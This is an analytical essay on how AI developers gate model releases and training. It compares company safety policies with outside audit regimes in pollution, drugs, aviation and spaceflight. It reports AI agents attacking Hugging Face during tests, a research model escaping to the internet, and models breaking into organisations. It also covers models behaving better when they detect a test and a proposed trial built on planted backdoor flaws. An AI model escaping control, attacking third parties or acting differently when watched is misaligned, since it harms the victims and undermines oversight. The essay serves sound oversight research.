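Anthropic also held back some work that summer. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Each of these pauses came after the company had an incident of its own. The closest thing to an earlier example was in July 2025, when Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests.

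| Decision | What had already gone wrong | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays its open-weight model, July 2025 | No known incident with the model | There was nothing to know |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Yes |
| Anthropic suspends evaluations and some training, August 2026 | Its models had broken into three organisations | Yes, by the time Anthropic announced the suspension |
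| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | A research model had reached the internet | Not yet; OpenAI disclosed it days later |

The September case is the most favourable to OpenAI of the three from 2026. Its executives acted before outsiders knew about the new escape, and the company says the pause put it at a disadvantage against its rivals. But lawmakers and reporters were already watching the company closely, and another attack on a third party's systems would have been disastrous for its business. The 2025 delay came without such pressure, though it cost OpenAI less because the company planned to release the model for free.

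Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos Preview also came before that summer's disclosures. It is probably the best sign that a company can act on a danger before the public sees an example of it.

A training pause is also easier for a company to accept than a cancelled launch, at least for a while. Customers kept paying for OpenAI's existing models during both pauses, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, between the two. The harm to the company came later, through slower progress on the models it would sell next.

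### What a list of cases can show

Company gates don't always hold, as the well-documented failure in Microsoft's Indian test shows. In these cases, gates tend to fail because executives set a launch date before the tests begin, decide that the gate doesn't cover a particular model, or treat a warning as one problem among many, and they rarely announce that they will ignore a danger.

The list doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose two companies each receive 100 serious safety objections. Executives at the first overrule 10 of them, and executives at the second overrule 50. Staff at the first company talk fairly freely, so half of the overruled objections reach the press. Staff at the second fear for their jobs, so only one in ten reaches the press. The public reads about five overruled objections at each company, although the second overrules its safety staff five times as often.

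OpenAI's staff have had reasons to keep quiet. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that former employees complained in 2024 about agreements that stopped them from criticising the company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any intellectual property. OpenAI disputes his account, but whichever side is right, the dismissals might discourage a colleague from reporting a rushed test.

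Successes are even harder to count. If a safety team asks for two more weeks and gets them, nobody has a reason to complain to a newspaper. The company may not want to publicise the delay either, because that would mean admitting the model had a problem. Some of the most useful refusals probably stop a model so early that it is never named.

Many articles about gate failures repeat each other, so counting them doesn't show how often gates fail. Fortune (2025) noted that much of the information in the OpenAI Files, a large collection that two watchdog groups published that year, had already appeared in the media. A reader who counts every retelling of the GPT-4o launch as new evidence will overestimate how often gates are known to have failed.

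In 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees asked OpenAI for better monitoring and were told about the schedule. After the attack, the company accepted a two-week pause and an extra 20% in computing costs, partly to get better monitoring. With many of the same executives, it did much more to prevent the danger once it had caused damage. That is a bad sign for a gate meant to prevent a first catastrophe, though one company's behaviour over a few months can't establish how the whole industry behaves.

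### The records that would settle the question

A company could settle much of this dispute about its own gates with a register of every gate decision. The register would have to include routine decisions on which everyone agreed, as well as refusals and models abandoned before launch.

Each entry would need to record when the company set its launch date, when the testers got the final model, when their results reached the approver and when the approver decided. If approvers regularly got the results the night before a launch, the gate was probably a formality. The entry should also list any tests the team planned but dropped, and why, to show whether a short testing period came from better software or from skipping tests.

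For each dispute, the register would need to record the objection, what the objector asked for, the approver's answer and what the company then did. It should include objections raised outside formal reviews, such as the emails about monitoring. It should also record every decision that a gate didn't apply to a model and name the person who made it. Otherwise, the register could show no problems even if the company had exempted its riskiest launches.

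Researchers could then compare how often similar objections succeeded under different amounts of commercial pressure. Suppose safety staff got the delay they asked for in 16 of 20 cases during quiet months, but in only 6 of 20 when a competitor had launched a model in the previous two weeks. Commercial pressure would be the likely explanation, unless the objections made after those launches were much weaker. If the two rates were about the same, defenders of company gates would have much better evidence than a list of well-publicised refusals.

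Even complete records would leave some doubt about how often executives overrule objections, because each company makes few major decisions. If executives overruled 10 of 20 objections, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Pooling records from several developers would narrow the range if they all counted objections the same way.

An auditor or a board committee could read the full register, and the public could get yearly totals of objections, delays, refusals and exemptions, so the companies wouldn't have to publish the details of any weapon or security flaw. Staff would have to make each entry at the time of the decision and keep every later change visible. Otherwise, after an incident, executives could rewrite an ignored warning as a minor technical question or make a forced pause look planned.

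## Does it matter who appoints, pays and hurries the approver?

Even a complete register of gate decisions would fill up slowly, but other industries have used outside approvers for decades, so researchers have far more decisions to study there. The best evidence is about how approvers are chosen and paid. Researchers disagree about the effects of deadlines, and the evidence on delegation and last-minute pressure comes mostly from disaster investigations.

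### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system barred an audit firm from examining the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories both told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants typically paid about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

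Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. For two years, they changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. These plants had to accept auditors whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

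The engineers also rechecked some plants that still hired their own auditors. For fine dust from boilers, those auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors often reported figures just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | Engineers' dust readings just below the limit |
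|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants they audited falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Under the new arrangement this fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

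In response, the plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this drop, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell the most, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

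The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because it was the dirtiest plants that cut their pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only when someone was likely to act on them. If a developer can ignore a bad report without consequences, better-chosen assessors might write more honest reports without affecting any launch.

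The experiment tested several changes as a package, so we can't tell which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. Random assignment without rechecks might have achieved little, since a plant could still have bribed its auditor. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked.

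India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* still predicts that unclear authority and poor transparency will damage the auditors' credibility.

California's new AI audit law, which lets developers choose their auditors, relies more on the kind of safeguards Gujarat already had. Gujarat's experience is a good reason not to assume that a code of conduct will be enough, although AI assessors, especially those that refuse fees, may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were.

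### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. The companies help pay their regulator, but unlike a factory in Gujarat, they can't switch to a more lenient one.

According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, but no law requires it to meet those targets. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which benefited patients who needed the drugs.

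In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The odds ratio for a safety withdrawal was 5.5, so if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, or a withdrawal rate from under 3% to about 36% in the same example.

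FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion. The authors corrected errors in their data but said the link still held, so it's safer to treat the original figures as a sign of a possible problem than as a measure of its size.

Carpenter published a broader analysis with different co-authors, and the argument continued. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and linked those approvals to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers suspected that officials cut short the last stage of a review, when they settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

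Their explanation is that everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can punish it by cutting the agency's budget. A bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. By approving before the review is finished, an official can avoid trouble that is certain and immediate, at a small risk of trouble later.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the link and called it "neither robust nor statistically significant". They argued that the 2012 study contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so they weren't neutral, but that doesn't make their criticism wrong. One alternative is that reviewers finish easy cases early and argue about difficult drugs until the deadline. Those drugs might have more problems later even if nobody rushed.

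*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern without official deadlines. It examined surges in approvals in December, at the ends of months and before holidays, when officials apparently want to finish pending work. About 20% of approvals came in the December surge, and these drugs were associated with more adverse effects. This supports the idea that hurry does harm, because holidays have less to do with how hard a drug is to review than official deadlines do. Companies may still time their applications in ways that affect the result.

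These studies suggest that a government reviewing AI models within 30 days should expect to make many of its decisions on day 28 or 29. It should record when each reviewer finishes and re-examine decisions made just before the deadline. The Cato Institute research brief *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* proposes a similar check for medicines, a "holding tank" in which officials would re-review some of the drugs they approved in busy periods before final approval.

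The drug studies don't show that 30 days is too short. They compare drugs whose reviews took many months, and they don't measure how long it takes to test a model for hacking ability. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a deadline matters only if the work would otherwise take longer. A 30-day limit is harmless if testers need ten days, but if they need 90, they have to leave out some of the work.

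A missed deadline also has a different effect in the two systems. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so an official who is short of time may be tempted to approve it too soon. The voluntary American review of AI models doesn't hold up a launch, so the greater danger there is that nobody completes the review.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, engineers checked designs and test results and certified on the agency's behalf that these met its rules. Boeing paid these engineers and made decisions about their careers.

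The arrangement drew little public attention until two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of this aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit. These plans set out how the company would show that each part of the design met the rules. Boeing employees approved the safety assessment of the system that included MCAS. That assessment relied on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, although one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees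 doing this certification work reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

The FAA also lacked information about MCAS. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then changed it so it could also act at low speed and move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group removed MCAS from its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

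These were separate failures, and only the first is about delegation. The FAA's own staff, whom Boeing neither hired nor paid, made the decision on training, and they got it wrong because they didn't know what the software could do. An embedded evaluator who works for an independent organisation would be better placed than Boeing's delegates to refuse a request from the company, but could be misled in the same way as the FAA's training experts.

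JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors that House investigators identified, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Neither party could say how the aircraft would have fared if the FAA had delegated fewer checks. Flying became much safer during decades when delegation was in use, so two crashes can't show that delegation usually fails.

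Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for it and give them an adviser inside the agency. Managers may not interfere with their work, and the FAA can fine those who do. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. For new designs, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating certain critical decisions.

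Congress's reform let Boeing keep paying the delegates but made it harder for the company to choose pliable ones or punish stubborn ones. An AI law could take the same approach to a developer's safety staff if outside assessors were too scarce to do all the work.

### Challenger and Columbia

Boeing's delegates worked under pressure for years. At NASA, the American space agency, an approver changed its answer in a single evening.

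On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals in the rockets stiffened in the cold, and the forecast was below freezing. The coldest previous launch had been at about 12°C. NASA managers challenged the recommendation on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

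Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to discuss the launch privately and talked for about half an hour. One told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved it over their engineers' objections. A seal failed the next day, and all seven crew members died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". The company seemed to have a veto, because NASA required its approval for the launch. But NASA was paying for the rockets and wanted to launch. The more senior NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

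The call also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but now they had to prove that this one wasn't, and their data couldn't do that. They had seen damage to the seals after the coldest launch, but also after a warm one. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision for years, thought the pressure that night explained less than NASA's long habit of accepting slightly worse seal damage after every safe return. If she was right, a more independent approver would have helped only by questioning those earlier decisions too.

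NASA lost Columbia on 1 February 2003, again with seven people aboard. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers didn't pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA was trying to launch part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Anyone who wanted to fly with a known fault would then have to persuade people whose budgets and careers didn't depend on the launch date.

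NASA later gave separate technical authorities to its engineering, safety and medical staff. No trial has tested this reform. The shuttle flew only 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and although it lost no crew on those flights, that isn't strong evidence that the reform worked. The shuttle lost two crews over its 135 missions, and even at that rate, 22 safe flights in a row would happen about 72% of the time.

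### Where the comparison with AI fails

An auditor in Gujarat could compare a dust reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but frontier AI has no settled limit of that kind. If two assessors disagree about whether a filter "sufficiently reduces" a risk, one of them may be biased, or they may interpret the phrase differently.

The engineers in Gujarat could also return to the same chimney and measure it again. AI tests are harder to repeat because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they try. The developer may also have changed the filter before the second test. A model can also detect a test and behave better than it would in use.

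Drug researchers could study hundreds of approvals and years of withdrawals and warnings. Aviation investigators had two crashes to study, but they could recover flight recorders and compare the crashes with millions of ordinary flights. Four AI developers that each launch three major models a year would produce only 12 cases a year, and nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to find out which approver was wrong.

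The market for AI assessment also differs from Gujarat's, where dozens of small audit firms competed on price. A few well-known organisations assess frontier models, and their reputations matter a great deal to them. Duflo and colleagues accept that such concentrated markets can give auditors better reasons to be honest, but they don't think recent American experience shows that reputation is enough. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems take far longer to understand than a factory boiler.

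### A trial of AI assessors

Researchers running a comparable study would need to know the right answers in advance, which they could do by building the flaws themselves. They might train 100 small models and hide a flaw in 80 of them, such as a dangerous ability that appears only after a certain phrase, or a monitor that ignores some of the model's actions. The other 20 would be sound, so an assessor couldn't score well by failing every model.

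Teams playing the developers would earn a bonus whenever a model passed. For half of the flawed models, the developer team would pick and pay its assessor, and could hire the same one again in later rounds. For the other half, the researchers would assign assessors at random and pay them the same fee from a pool. Within each half, some assessors would get 30 days and others 60. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this design would separate the effect of the appointment from that of the deadline, and the equal fees would rule out higher pay as an explanation for any difference.

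Suppose the assessors developers chose missed 30% of the flaws and the assigned ones missed 6%, a drop about as large as the one in Gujarat. With 40 flawed models in each group, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. If assignment reduced the miss rate only to 20%, the researchers would need almost 300 flawed models in each group for about the same chance. They could afford that many only if the models were very cheap, and such models might also be easier to inspect than a frontier system.

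They could supplement the trial with rechecks of real frontier models. A second team, with the same access and the same version of the model, would repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests. The first team would know that a recheck might happen, but not which tests it would cover. Some disagreement would be normal because the tests are difficult. But if the first team's results were usually more favorable to the developer, and mainly when the developer had picked that team, difficulty alone would not explain the pattern well.

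## Who writes the criteria, and which checkpoints do they cover?

In such a trial, the researchers would define a flaw in advance, and developers could not change the definition. In practice, developers write most of the criteria for their own models and can revise them at any time, even after seeing the results.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, raises its capability threshold from five test networks to seven on Sunday night. Its model broke into six, so on Monday it no longer counts as dangerous, and nobody has broken a rule. But if three of the ten networks run software so old that no real target still uses it, the old threshold measures the danger badly, and an approver who can't change it may hold back models that pose no threat. Outsiders can tell a convenient revision from a sensible one only if they know who approved it, why, and whether the company already had the model's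 results.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, and the company pledged to pause if it couldn't adopt them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from the same year, recommended much the same approach to all developers.

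Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It therefore made its most demanding promises before working out what they would require.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, came after Anthropic's own review found late tests and other lapses. It allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, but the change also doubled the time a new ability could go unnoticed.

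Another rule in the first version called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. This was too ambitious, because Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't predict that far with confidence. An approver with no power to revise the rule would have had to fail every model or rely on a guess to approve them.

Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the lower one if it can fully automate entry-level research.

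Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change minor, though it made the change in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

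The largest revision also came when a model was close to a threshold. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had made the difficult decision that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold for AI research. Transformer reported at the time that the company would now keep going if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic probably didn't drop the pledge to get Opus 4.6 approved. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of a misaligned model, and the company published a similar report for Opus 4.6 anyway.

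Anthropic's stated reasons were broader. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

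Anthropic also thought that governments were moving slowly and that the higher levels might require safeguards no single company could provide. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

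Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and Risk Reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but none of the February 2026 models required this.

A critic can answer that unclear test results are a reason to be more careful. Anthropic itself took that view when it applied stricter safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold. The argument about impossible safeguards is weaker still, because a pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate is meant for the case in which a company can't provide them. If the pledge lapses whenever a rival is close behind, it won't bind the company when commercial pressure is strongest.

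Anthropic's best defence is that pausing alone might only let a less careful company take the lead. It also announced the change openly. This was more honest than keeping the pledge but defining ASL-4 so weakly that the pledge meant nothing, though it doesn't make version 3.0 binding.

Three more versions followed within about three months. Version 3.1 clarified that the upper threshold for AI research means doubling the rate at which AI improves, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tools let researchers do twice as much work but models improved only 30% faster because of a chip shortage, the model behind those tools wouldn't cross the threshold. Anthropic said version 3.0 had always meant this.

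Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its say over outside reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic had already called its evidence on biology ambiguous, and within weeks of the revision it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Readers can't tell from the log's summary whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross, but they can check the wording in the marked-up copy that Anthropic publishes. Version 3.3 was still the latest version in early July 2026.

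### OpenAI's framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version dropped the "medium" level, which OpenAI had given GPT-4o in 2024, and kept only the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI also promised Safeguards Reports and more automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. No model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks until Astra did, more than 16 months after the second version came out, so OpenAI didn't write that version's threshold around a model it was about to launch.

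The second version also contains the clause about rivals with weaker safeguards, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. How hard it is to meet that condition depends on which attackers get past each company's filter.

In an invented example, 10% of attackers can get past the rival's filter and 1% can get past OpenAI's. If the filters fail independently, 10.9% of attackers can get help from at least one model (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). If OpenAI then relaxes its filter so that 5% get past it, the total rises to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). Relaxing the filter therefore adds 3.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 4 points it would add if the rival didn't exist.

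But if everyone who can beat OpenAI's relaxed filter can also beat the rival's, then 10% of attackers get help either way, and the adjustment adds no risk. The added risk probably falls between these two cases, and OpenAI would estimate it itself. The company doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment.

OpenAI announced the next rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after finding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to extend the framework across training and deployment. Constantin reported that most of the existing text dated from December 2023, before AI agents could do much on their own.

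This revision also came after a model had neared a threshold, but the interim rules were stricter than the old ones. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

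On 28 September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and it doesn't appear to have published the framework by early December. It has continued to use the old thresholds. It rated Astra as Critical on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*) and gave a model for security researchers the same rating in November (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Its criteria are therefore spread across the 2025 document and several later posts, and it is unclear which would prevail if they conflicted.

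| Revision | Main change | Was a model near the old limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | No known case, but the company had missed the old deadline |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | No known case |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Yes; ASL-3 safeguards came into use that month |
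| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; Risk Reports added | Yes, in AI research |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Possibly; the evidence on biology was ambiguous |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Two thresholds; clause about rivals | Not for Critical cyber ability |
| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 2026 | Unpublished; stricter interim rules | Yes, in cyberattacks |

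It is harder to find out who approved these changes. Anthropic's log lists the changes in each version but not the people who approved them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework. The board's safety committee has been responsible for approving the launch criteria since September 2024, so it presumably approved version 2. OpenAI didn't name an approver for the rewrite in its August announcement.

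Several senior managers at OpenAI can propose updates to its separate Frontier Governance Framework, including its top lawyer and the heads of safety systems and information security. OpenAI reviews the document at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. No update is known to have needed outside consent.

### Harm before release

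Criteria only help at checkpoints where someone applies them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in an internal test. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Good tests of dangerous abilities often require reduced safeguards, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, when its filters are on. A gate at release doesn't cover the risks during testing.

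OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the attack, it focused on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which the company considered the riskiest work. It didn't cover all other tool use, and the evaluation that led to the attack went unmonitored. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, though that figure comes from a lawsuit the company is contesting.

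Internal deployment brings different dangers. OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. A model with that access could leak secrets or damage the systems meant to control it before any customer uses it.

Earlier checks also provide evidence that a final round of tests may miss. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. The company also found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. These results suggest that final tests are informative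 but can mislead an approver who relies on them alone.

### Which stages the rules cover

OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies on sealed environments. According to ITHome, it no longer connects the environments for frontier training to the live internet. A system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

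Once staff can use a model, the company depends more on alignment tests and live monitoring because the model has access to much more. For external deployment, the company also adds protection against misuse by customers.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, which leaves the start of the research stage without one. The safety cases it proposed in September would fill this gap for large reinforcement learning runs, but not for pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text.

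Other developers' policies vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to test models before deployment, during training and afterwards, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. These are shared themes, so they don't establish that every developer has a gate at every stage. A reporting schedule is also different from a commitment to halt. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report every few months can reveal a problem, but Anthropic doesn't have to pause training until the report is finished.

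The main laws and codes cover stages before release, but they mostly leave the decision to the developer. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing, using or selling it only if they judge the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. A developer that complies still doesn't need anyone's permission to let its staff use a model.

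OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both. The risks it covers include a model evading its developer's controls, so it extends to incidents inside the company. However, OpenAI writes in the framework that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". That wording allows an early assessment but doesn't set a point at which training must stop for one.

| Rules | Training | Testing and internal use | Release |
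|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards for Critical models | Safeguards for Critical models | Safeguards for High and Critical models |
| OpenAI's guidelines and account, September and November 2026 | Safety case for large reinforcement learning runs | Review before internal deployment | Review before external deployment |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.3, May 2026 | Pauses at the company's discretion | No gate described in the public log | Risk Reports on deployed models |
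| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Developer judges whether risks are acceptable | Developer judges whether risks are acceptable | Developer judges whether risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | No separate gate | Developer assesses internal use and reports to the state | Developer publishes a report on the model |
| US review, June 2026 order | Developer may ask whether a model is covered | Reportedly limits staff use during the review | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

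The American review comes closest to an outside check before launch. However, its criteria are unpublished, and it starts when a model is nearly ready for partners. Most of the testing that could go wrong has probably happened by then.

### Proposals for shared criteria

If every developer had to meet the same criteria, a company would lose less by being strict and would find it harder to relax a rule alone. OpenAI has proposed versions of this several times. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 21 September 2026) called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 22 November that developers should agree on which monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold.

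On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for adequate safeguards at each new level of AI ability. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

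The proposal would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it reads in small pieces called tokens. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity is more precise than the thresholds that Anthropic found so ambiguous, but companies can't compare their numbers directly if their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage an overall probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2², or 4. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look far better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

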